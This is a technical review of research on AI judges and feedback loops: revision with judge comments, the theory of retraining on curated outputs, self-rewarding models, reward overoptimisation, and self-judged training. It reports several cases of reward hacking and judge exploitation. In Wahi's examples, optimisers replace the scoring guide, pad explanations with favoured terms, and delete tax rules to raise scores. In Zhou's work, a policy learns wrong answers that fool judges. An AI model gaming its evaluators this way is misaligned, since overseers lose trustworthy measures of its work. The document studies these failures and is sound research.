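Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked how much the outcome depends on what the judge can see. Two small models wrote 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the answers, and the models revised them. A program scored the revisions, because a second AI judge might have shared the first one's errors and counted them as improvements.

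The initial answers met 84% of the requirements. One revision raised this to about 88% when the judge saw both the instruction and the answer, but lowered it to 70% when the judge saw only the answer. The most important comparison is with a third group of models, which were told to revise without any comments and reached 87%.

The models fixed about as many failed requirements with comments from the judge that saw only the answers (90) as they did without comments (98), but they broke far more requirements that they had already met (331, compared with 56). The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the models broke the other 146 through edits aimed at something else.

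Further rounds made this worse. In a three-round run, the pass rate with this judge fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. The judge could raise new complaints in each round, and it could not detect harm done by the previous one. When Kumar and colleagues used the judge that was given the instructions, sampled it three times and pooled its complaints, the pass rate rose to about 93% and levelled off. With only one sample from that judge, the rate ended at 87%, below the 90% that the models reached by revising without comments.

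Few developers would use a judge that has not seen the task. It is more common for the judge to see the user's question but lack other information, such as the company's rules or the documents the answer is based on. Kumar and colleagues tested two such cases. A judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm as one that saw neither. On factual questions, revising with comments from a judge that lacked the source material lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Revising without any comments lowered it by 3.0, so the judge may not have added to the loss.

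On arithmetic problems, revising without comments was the worst option. It lowered accuracy by 19 points, and the models turned 69 of the 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. A judge that could not see the problem did much less harm, probably in part because a solution stayed unchanged if the judge had no complaint, while the plain instruction to revise applied to every solution. Only a list of errors from the answer key improved the results, by 3 points.

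Both studies come from companies. In both, the judge's comments helped little more than a plain request for a second draft unless the comments were accurate. For revision, a judge that raises few false alarms seems more useful than one that finds every fault, because each false alarm could prompt a change to work that was already correct.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

A loop can also revise the judge's instructions. In Wahi's pipeline for rating software code from 1 to 5, a second model, the optimiser, rewrote the instructions, and the pipeline kept the version that gave the lowest average error. A rating of 4 where the reference rating was 3 counted as an error of 1.

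In an early version of this system, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge had no criteria to apply, so it wrote prose without any ratings. The program that read its answers found no numbers and filled in a 3 for every rating. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder as the best instructions it had found.

This can happen because 3 is the middle of the scale. Suppose the reference ratings for three pieces of code are 2, 3 and 4, and a slightly generous judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge correctly identifies the best one, but its average error is 1.33. Rating all three pieces 3 would lower the average error to 0.67 without distinguishing between them. A measure of whether the judge ranked the code correctly would have exposed the problem.

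The fault was in a few lines of error-handling code that nobody had thought of as part of the scoring, and the judge's biases played little part. It occurred even though the system had reference ratings from outside the judge, which a fully closed loop lacks. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the fault, although the same paper lists the incident among the changes that automatic checks rejected.

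Ordinary rewriting of the instructions did no such damage, but it did not help much either. Wahi reports six versions of the code judge. The first matched the reference rating exactly for 46% of the 54 code directories. The next four, which had stricter definitions, score limits for known types of fault, or extra checking steps, matched 43% to 46%. The sixth kept the wording of the criteria but made the judge write its reasons before its score, and it matched 52%.

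Wahi concludes that changing the structure of the judge's output works better than changing the advice it gets. This is plausible, since a judge that gives its score first may then only look for reasons to defend it. But the gain over the original instructions was three directories out of 54. Agreement was 80% on the 15 directories Wahi had used for tuning and 52% on the full set. This looks like overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its test items, though the reference ratings for the other 39 came from a model instead of engineers, which may have contributed to the drop.

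In the more worrying cases, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of the system under test and found a weakness in the judge by itself. One of Wahi's systems reviewed contracts, and a judge checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain terms, and changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the system was no better at finding problems in the contracts.

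An optimiser will also exploit errors in the reference answers. In another of Wahi's examples, a data error had labelled a contract as acceptable although it lacked required tax clauses. The system rightly objected, but the judge followed the label and marked the objection as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions, which raised the system's score but left it unable to catch the same omission in other contracts. A developer who discovers an error like this can at least restore the old instructions, because the model itself has not changed.

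## The mathematics of retraining on the best-scored outputs

Retraining a model on the outputs a judge model scores highest changes the model, and each round then starts from the changed version. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads when a generator learns only from its own selected outputs. They had human selectors in mind, such as users of the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. A public training dataset contains the pictures that users chose to enlarge. But the mathematics only requires each output to have a score, so it applies equally to a judge model.

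### Sampling, selecting and retraining

Let p_t(x) be the probability that the generator produces output x in round t, and let r(x) be the output's reward, meaning its score. Each round has three steps:

1. The generator produces K outputs independently.
2. The selector keeps one of them. Output x_k survives with probability e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))). For K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
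3. After many such selections, the developer trains the next generator to produce outputs in the same proportions as the survivors.

Since x could be any of the K candidates, its new probability is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · E[K e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 outputs)],

where E is the average over the possible rivals. When K is very large, the sum in the denominator comes close to K times M_t, the average of e^r over everything the generator produces. The two Ks cancel, which leaves

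p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^(r(x)) / M_t.

Each round therefore multiplies every output's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M_t is the same for all outputs, so the odds between any two of them are multiplied by e raised to the difference in their rewards.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers open with a compliment to the user, and the judge gives these answers 0.5 more reward than the rest. The odds of a compliment start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, in each round. A smaller K slows this down:

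| Answers with a compliment | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After four rounds | 22% | 32% | 45% |
| After ten rounds | 53% | 82% | 94% |

Ferbach and colleagues point out that no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in one round, so a small K slows growth, though not by much. Even at K = 2, compliments reach 94% after twenty rounds.

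Many pipelines keep only the top-scored output, which is faster still. If every answer with a compliment outscores every answer without one, keeping the best of four raises the share of answers with compliments from 10% to 34%, 81% and 99.9% in three rounds. In that case the size of the judge's preference doesn't matter, because an advantage of 0.01 wins as reliably as an advantage of 5.

### Where the loop ends

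The average of e^r rises in every round until all outputs have the same reward. With a very large K, each rise equals the variance of e^r divided by its average. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

((K − 1) / K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the starting generator can reach. The loop therefore moves fastest when the outputs differ most. In the example with a very large K, compliments gain about 5 points in the first round, 12 in the fifth, when they are near half of all answers, and only 3 in the tenth. Because the average of e^r can't exceed e^(r*), the rises must shrink to nothing, so the variance must too.

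The main theorem assumes that the reward function is fixed and has an upper limit, and that the starting generator has some chance of producing an output with the highest reward. With repeated retraining, the generator then converges to its starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs. Those outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other, and the probability of any other output falls to zero.

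The loop can only select among things the generator already did at the start, but even a very rare behavior can become common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 initially opens with a short poem, and the reward is 1.0 for opening with a poem, 0.5 for opening with a compliment and 0 for a plain answer. With a very large K, 12% of answers open with a poem after ten rounds and 96% do after twenty.

As in the earlier bullet-point example, the result is the same whether or not the judge's preference is justified. If the judge gave the extra 0.5 for checked arithmetic instead of compliments, the shares would not change. When the judge is an AI, the proof mentioned in the paper's title shows only that the loop optimises the judge's preferences.

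A judge usually rewards both quality and style. Its style preferences do little harm if some answers have both, but they cause trouble when the two conflict. Suppose a judge gives 0.3 for being correct and 0.5 for sounding certain, and on a difficult question the generator's correct answers are all hesitant while its wrong ones are all confident. The wrong answers then score 0.2 higher. If the two kinds start out equally common, 88% of the answers are wrong after ten rounds, even though the judge rewards correctness.

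Ferbach and colleagues also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots that raises a model's average reward but penalises moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result gives each output a probability proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β). After t rounds of selection with a very large K, the probability is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)), which is the same formula with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining therefore have the same effect as one full run of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1, and each further round corresponds to a weaker penalty. Choosing when to stop retraining has the same effect as setting β in advance, though a developer may not realise it.

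One experiment tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 of them, selected by an image classifier with no person involved. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the generator ended up producing planes. When the reward was its confidence in whichever category it thought most likely, no category should have had an advantage, yet the mix became more uneven with each round. The classifier was probably surer about some categories than others, so the loop favored those categories.

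### Selectors that pull in different directions

A pipeline may have several selectors, and some may have different aims from the rest. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a fraction φ of the selections follow a second reward, q, the update for a very large K becomes

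p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ) · e^(r(x)) / M_t + φ · e^(q(x)) / Q_t],

where Q_t is the average of e^q. The outcome depends on the covariance between e^r and e^q, which is positive if outputs that score well on one tend to score well on the other. When it is positive, the average of e^r still climbs to its maximum, despite the corrupted selections. When it is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee this in general, and they find that adding real data to each round is not enough to restore the guarantee.

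A negative covariance does not always stop the loop. In the compliment example, suppose a fraction φ of the selections favour answers without compliments by the same 0.5. If φ is below about 38%, compliments still take over, but more slowly. At φ = 30%, they reach 55% of answers after ten rounds instead of 94%. Between 38% and 62%, the two styles settle into a stable mix, and above 62% the compliments die out.

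These numbers also apply to panels of judges, because the formula does not depend on which selectors are corrupt. Judges that select against compliments would only slow the effect of a biased majority unless they made more than about 38% of the selections. Neutral judges would help even less. If a neutral judge made half of the selections, compliments would still reach 60% after ten rounds and eventually take over, because that judge would never select against them.

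Ordinary variation between selectors doesn't stop the process either. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves, under conditions similar to those of Ferbach and colleagues, that the expected value of e^r still rises in each round when individual preferences fluctuate around a common reward. The stable mix in the example suggests that lasting disagreement has a different effect, and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection by several reward functions can preserve diversity.

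### Generators that train on one another's outputs

Developers often train models on text from other companies' models, so a feedback loop can run through several models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents this with a matrix of weights, W. The entry w_ij is the share of model i's synthetic training data that comes from model j, so each row adds up to 1, as in a trust matrix. In every round, each model trains on its own real data and on synthetic data, which gets λ times the weight of the real data.

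Each model i has an amplification factor, g_i, which measures how strongly its retraining magnifies a change in the synthetic data it receives. If multiplying each row i of W by g_i gives a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is below 1, the models return to their settled state after a small disturbance.

Suppose two models train only on each other's outputs, and the first multiplies a disturbance by at most 2 and the second by at most 0.4. A disturbance that passes through both comes back at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as large, so it fades over repeated passes, even though the first model can double it. If the second model's factor were 0.6, the product would be 1.2, and the disturbance would no longer be guaranteed to fade. In a larger network, one cycle with a product above 1 is enough to lose this guarantee, however stable the other models are.

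Stability has a cost, because the models also become more alike. When the weights are symmetric, all models have the same λ and each model can match its training data exactly, Wei and colleagues show that

variance between models' outputs ≤ variance between their real datasets / (1 + λμ)²,

where μ measures how well connected the network is. If each model draws its synthetic data equally from all of them, μ is 1. With equal weight on real and synthetic data, at most a quarter of the original variance then survives. With four times as much weight on synthetic data, at most 4% does.

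In tests with four image generators with access to different CIFAR-10 categories, denser connections and more synthetic data generally made the outputs converge faster. Generators that trained only on their own outputs did not converge, though Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between those outputs to unstable training rather than useful variety.

This theory doesn't include a judge, but adding one to the simple two-style model shows why the network matters. Suppose one chatbot opens 10% of its answers with compliments and another never does. If both train on a judge's selections from their pooled answers, with a very large K and the usual advantage of 0.5, each chatbot opens 8% of its answers with compliments after one round and 89% after ten. If the second chatbot had trained only on selections from its own answers, it would never have acquired the habit, because the judge would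 have had no compliments to select.

### A judge that changes with the data

So far this section has treated the judge as fixed, but developers may retrain it on recent outputs. The judge then shapes the generator, whose outputs shape the next judge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the general problem of a model that changes the data it will later learn from. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

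They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has caused gives the same model back. A stable judge would be one that came out of retraining unchanged after the generator had adapted to it. Repeated retraining reaches such a point, whatever the starting model, if

ε < γ / s.

ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, must curve upwards around its minimum with a strength of at least γ, and s limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εs/γ. For example, if γ is 1 and s is 2, ε must be below 0.5 to guarantee that the distance shrinks, and at ε = 0.25 the distance at least halves each time.

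Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions is missing. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A judge and a generator could cycle in a similar way over a stock phrase. The judge penalises the phrase when it is common, so the generator drops it. The next judge then has no examples from which to learn the penalty, and the phrase returns.

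A judge can be stable without being correct. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case in which the outcome is a part the model cannot influence plus b times the model's last prediction. Suppose the people who rate answers for the judge's training data can see its previous score, and an answer's rating is 2 plus half of that score (b = 0.5). Starting from 0, the judge's score moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on with each retraining, and settles at 4. This score is stable, but it is twice the part of the rating that does not depend on the judge. If b were 1.2, the scores would grow without limit.

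Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions allows retraining to settle under stronger feedback. With a penalty of weight δ, it settles if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Another method is to rescale the predictions together to a fixed overall size after each round. They then converge to the right proportions for any positive b, although slowly if b is large. In Hardt's example, clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently an item appears and 10% on its quality, but repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

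This is the most encouraging result for scoring loops, but it depends on two conditions that AI judges may not meet. First, the fixed part has to reflect quality. If another model supplies the ratings and always favours long answers, that preference is also fixed, and retraining will settle on it. Second, the feedback has to be equally strong for every item. Suppose answer A deserves a score of 3 and B deserves 2, but the feedback strength b is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, perhaps because raters rely more on the judge's score when an answer is hard to check. Hardt's formula, the fixed part divided by 1 − b, gives 3.75 for A and 4 for B, so the worse answer ranks first.

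A developer can also estimate the feedback before the judge settles. In the first example, the scores rose by 1 and then by 0.5, so b is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Subtracting b times one score from the next gives the fixed part, 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. This works only if the raters and the strength of the feedback stay the same between rounds.

### What the theorems assume

All of these results simplify real training, but they do so in different ways:

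| Result | What the model can learn | Data in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues: convergence to the highest reward | Any distribution | Unlimited |
| Wei and Zhang: corrupted selection | Any distribution | Unlimited |
| Wei and colleagues: networks of generators | Limited by its parameters | Unlimited |
| Perdomo and colleagues: stable retraining | Limited by its parameters | Unlimited, with a version for finite samples |
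| Hardt: stable signals | Any prediction rule, with a version for limited models | Unlimited, with a version for single samples |

With unlimited data, even the rarest output is included in the selection. But if only one answer in 10,000 opens with a poem, a real pipeline that samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing poems entirely. Training on the other answers may then make poems even rarer, so the model could end up opening with compliments instead. The final style can therefore depend on luck in the first few rounds as well as on the judge.

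Finite samples can also narrow a model's outputs when no judge is involved. In Hardt's idealised version, a language model that retrains on its own unselected outputs never changes, because it learns exactly the distribution it already had. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used small language models that wrote logical expressions, training each generation from scratch on 10,000 of the previous one's outputs. By the 39th generation, the model was producing only one expression.

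The sampling temperature was probably part of the cause. This setting controls how strongly a model favours its more likely words. Briesch and colleagues used 0.8, which raises each word's probability to the power of 1.25 before rescaling. If a model picks one word 60% of the time and another 40%, and each new model learns the sampled proportions exactly, this setting alone changes the split to 98% and 2% after ten rounds. So a loss of variety in a real pipeline does not by itself show that a judge caused it.

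The finite-sample version of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is of little use for text because the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features in the data, and text has a great many. The theorem also requires a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally don't have, so the condition ε < γ/s cannot guarantee that a language-model judge will converge.

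Limited capacity also matters because a real language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes. Training it to compliment customers may therefore change how it writes code. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, training can raise the probability of one output without affecting any other, except through the rescaling, so the theorem can't be used to predict such side effects.

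## Training a model on a judge's scores

Experiments on real language models can show what these theorems leave out. Developers train on a judge's scores in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the judge changes along with the generator.

### From a frozen reward model to a model that judges itself

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer freezes the reward model once it has learned from people's choices. The generator, called the policy in this setting, then writes answers and adjusts its parameters to raise

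R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where R(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.46 points. Only the policy changes. If the reward model likes long answers a little too much, that preference never grows, but the policy can follow it further with every step.

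With AI feedback, a separate judge model replaces human raters. In Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), a language model critiques and improves answers, a reward model learns from the resulting data, and the developer uses the reward model to train the policy. Any bias in the judge can therefore reach the policy, and it can grow if the developer uses the trained policy as the next judge.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model for both jobs. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the grades ranked the answers as people had. Each later round had four steps:

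1. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model graded every answer out of 5, three times, and the pipeline averaged the grades.
3. The highest- and lowest-graded answers formed a pair, unless their grades were equal.
4. Training raised the probability of the winner relative to the loser, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

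The same parameters produce the answers and the grades, so each round of training changes both. A model that learns to write in a certain style may also come to grade that style more generously. People provide no input after the start.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a model evaluate its own judgments, in addition to writing and grading answers. The model graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, it compared its written judgments in pairs and picked the better ones. The researchers then trained it to judge using the winning judgments and to answer using the winning answers.

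| Training loop | What changes | Where a preference can build up |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | The policy | The outputs |
| AI feedback from a separate judge | The policy, and the reward model if the developer retrains it | The outputs and the reward model |
| Self-rewarding | One model that answers and grades | The outputs and the grades |
| Meta-rewarding | One model that answers, grades and compares its own judgments | The outputs, the grades and the standard for good grading |

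### Early gains and where they stopped

Yuan and colleagues tested their model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.9% before the model trained on its own grades, and rose to 15.4%, 20.4% and 23.0% over successive rounds of training. The last round added about half as much as the one before, and the researchers expected the gains to stop. The model improved on most kinds of question but not on mathematics or logical reasoning.

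GPT-4 was outside the loop, but it is also an AI judge with its own biases, so part of the gain could come from style. One known problem is length. Wu and colleagues report that self-rewarding makes answers longer in each round because the judge gives long ones higher scores. They corrected for this by training on the shortest of the answers with near-top grades and by using a win rate adjusted for length. Over four rounds, their method raised the adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%, while self-rewarding with the same correction reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions, their method scored 29.1% and self-rewarding scored 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

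There is less evidence that the model became a better judge. In its first version, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) compared the model's choices with GPT-4's on 170 pairs of answers. The original Llama agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of them and the final meta-rewarded model on 57.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not stay higher.

The same experiment gives a clear example of a preference reinforcing itself. When the model compared two of its own judgments, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average grade for a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging role in only the first two of the four rounds, and they describe the drift towards high grades as one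 of the method's main limitations.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training can go wrong even when the reward model is frozen. In reward-model overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one, so the reward model learned to score longer answers higher. As the policy's answers grow from 150 words to 300, their score and quality both rise. At 800 words the score is higher still, although nobody rated an answer that long and most readers would prefer a shorter one.

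Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in 2023 using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, which let them measure quality throughout training. They found that larger reward models and more preference data reduce the problem, while policy size does not change the shape of the curve, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025).

Wolf and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model helps. In each of four rounds, a small policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled which answers were better, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the new reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive over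 the same distance, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the gold ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

The best version kept the labels from every round and restarted the policy from the original model each time. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised in the second round and never recovered.

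This is good evidence for fresh labels, but it doesn't show that retraining alone would help, because the gold model gave new information in each round that the policy could not influence. In a closed loop, the labels would come from the policy or its judge, and the reward model could learn the same mistakes again. WebRL, a method for models that operate computer screens, trains the reward model on the policy's own attempts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem for such models.

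The fault can also lie in the formula that turns verdicts into a reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran a method called FactGRPO, whose reward depends mainly on S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. If every claim is supported, an answer with three claims gets 0.75 and one with nine gets 0.90. The model can therefore raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements, even if the judge assesses each one correctly. The trained model's accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but fell sharply on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The drop appeared with two different judges.

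### Wrong answers that convince more judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from correctness when a model trains on its own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then judged them without seeing the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou used the answer key only to measure the results.

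On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. These are the figures for one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
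| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel in the last row accepted 55% of wrong answers after training, even though it required a unanimous vote, mostly because each judge was lenient. It had already accepted 44% before training, so training added only 11 points (21 on average over the three runs). Shared errors also explain less than they seem to, since three independent judges that accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of wrong answers would all accept the same one 47% of the time.

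A further test gives better evidence that errors learned against some judges also fool others. Zhou trained the policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training but belongs to the same model family as the policy, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

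Zhou also trained a model with rewards for correct answers instead of the judge's approval, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, so the training method itself did not cause the problem.

Zhou also derives a limit on that gap. If a is the share of correct answers, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

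gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

A judge can overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 points, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. Zhou deliberately left room for a large gap by keeping accuracy low, switching off the model's reasoning and asking for only an answer with a short trace. With step-by-step reasoning, the models got 76–88% of the problems right and the judge overrated them by only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89% accuracy, the judge slightly underrated it.

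The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where a model often fails. On recent programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote correct programs less than a third of the time, even with its reasoning switched on. Zhou had it judge 16 attempts at each problem and keep the one it scored highest. Without any training, the gap between its scores and the programs' actual correctness grew from 20 points with one attempt to 59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that were correct rose only from 27% to 29%.

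When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, probably because it judged its own answers more strictly from the start.

### Does a judge score how plausible an answer looks?

Zhou argues that a judge without a reference answer scores plausibility instead of correctness once it sees an answer. The main evidence is that Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before scoring, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first.

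The judges in that comparison may have differed in more than the order of their steps. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens (words or word fragments) and asked for the score before the explanation, so it had little room to calculate. The same model solved only 21% of the test problems when it generated answers under a similar restriction. The judge that answered first got 97% right, so it must have had room to work the problems out. The experiment shows that a judge is easy to fool when it doesn't work the problems out, which is a weaker claim than Zhou's.

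Zhou's programming results also don't fit the strong version of the claim. Qwen3-8B judged each program without a reference and accepted about 95% of the correct programs but only 26% of the wrong ones. A judge that scored only plausibility could do this only if correct programs looked much more plausible than wrong ones. Judges like this one seem to respond to both correctness and plausibility. Selection can still exploit their response to plausibility, and picking the program this judge scored highest out of 16 produced a gap of 38 points.

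A model can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge has the reference answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on GSM8K with a Qwen2.5-1.5B judge that received the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty to restrain the policy, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The judge may have been too small to compare responses with the reference well.

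*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that findings are inconsistent on whether good solvers are also good judges. Zhou's measurements of inflated approval are convincing for models that are often wrong, but the evidence for the explanation still comes mostly from one study.

### Biases that grow and shrink over repeated rounds

A feedback loop can also change which requests a model learns from. If an assistant serves one group of users badly, those users may leave, and the next model trains on fewer of their requests. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this process with a series of models, each trained on text from the one before.

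In one of the researchers' three tasks, the model continued news articles. The starting data had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and the researchers lowered the left-leaning share in each round, as if left-leaning readers were gradually leaving. After each round, a classifier labelled the political leaning of the model's continuations of 1,000 articles from a balanced test set, so about half of an unbiased model's continuations would lean right.

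| Llama-3.1-8B, with training continued from the previous round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning continuations, trained on its own text | 56% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Right-leaning continuations, trained on real articles | 56% | 57% | 60% | 60% |

The second row has the same changing mix of articles, so the mix alone accounts for about 4 points of the rise. The other 11 or so points come from the model learning from its own text. The writing also became less coherent, and accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 58.2% to 56.5%. When the researchers retrained the original model in each round instead of continuing from the last one, the right-leaning share rose only to 65%. Preference bias also grew in a second task about creative preferences.

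The third task was mathematics, where the two groups were easy and hard questions. Here the bias shrank because the difference in accuracy between the groups became smaller. The simplest explanation is that the model was getting worse at the easy questions, where its accuracy had further to fall, so the smaller gap is probably not an improvement. Consistent with this, adding the data from earlier rounds helped the model keep its mathematical ability and slowed the narrowing of the gap.

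The experiment does not show how fast real users would leave, because the researchers set that rate in advance. The basic version also has no judge, and a judge's preferences could strengthen or weaken the drift.

### Loops in which judge and generator both improved

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for training without new human data. In its system, a Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores the answers. Higher scores increase the Solver's reward and reduce the Challenger's.

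The Judge learns too, but not from its own scores. Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer.
- An answer that the models assemble from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

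This method avoids the feedback loop in self-rewarding, where the answer the judge scores highest becomes the next example of a good answer. If the judge has become biased towards long answers, it can't label a long answer as the winner of a pair.

The system raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven sets of maths problems from 44.3% to 51.2%, and its average on three general exams from 43.0% to 52.9%. These tests have known answers, so a judge's preferences can't inflate the scores. The system kept improving for ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked after two. The Judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models.

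Most of this did not depend on retraining the Judge. A version with a frozen Judge kept pace for the first three rounds and then levelled off. These are the total gains over the starting model:

| Type of task | Frozen Judge | Judge that also learns |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | 7.8 points | 9.5 points |
| Open-ended | 6.8 points | 11.2 points |

Retraining the Judge helped most on the open-ended tasks, but other AI judges score those tasks, so the evidence is weaker. The Judge began as a published reward model already trained on preference data, so the system had outside information to build on. Chu and colleagues also used the test scores to decide when to stop training each method, which a developer without such tests could not do.

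The labels were also sometimes wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. The Solver's answer beat the Challenger's in 88% of comparisons in the first round, but in only about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. The assembled answers won only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70–80% in the later ones. The Judge was therefore learning from many wrong labels in the early rounds. The system improved anyway, possibly because the Solver-Challenger pairs were reliable at that stage.

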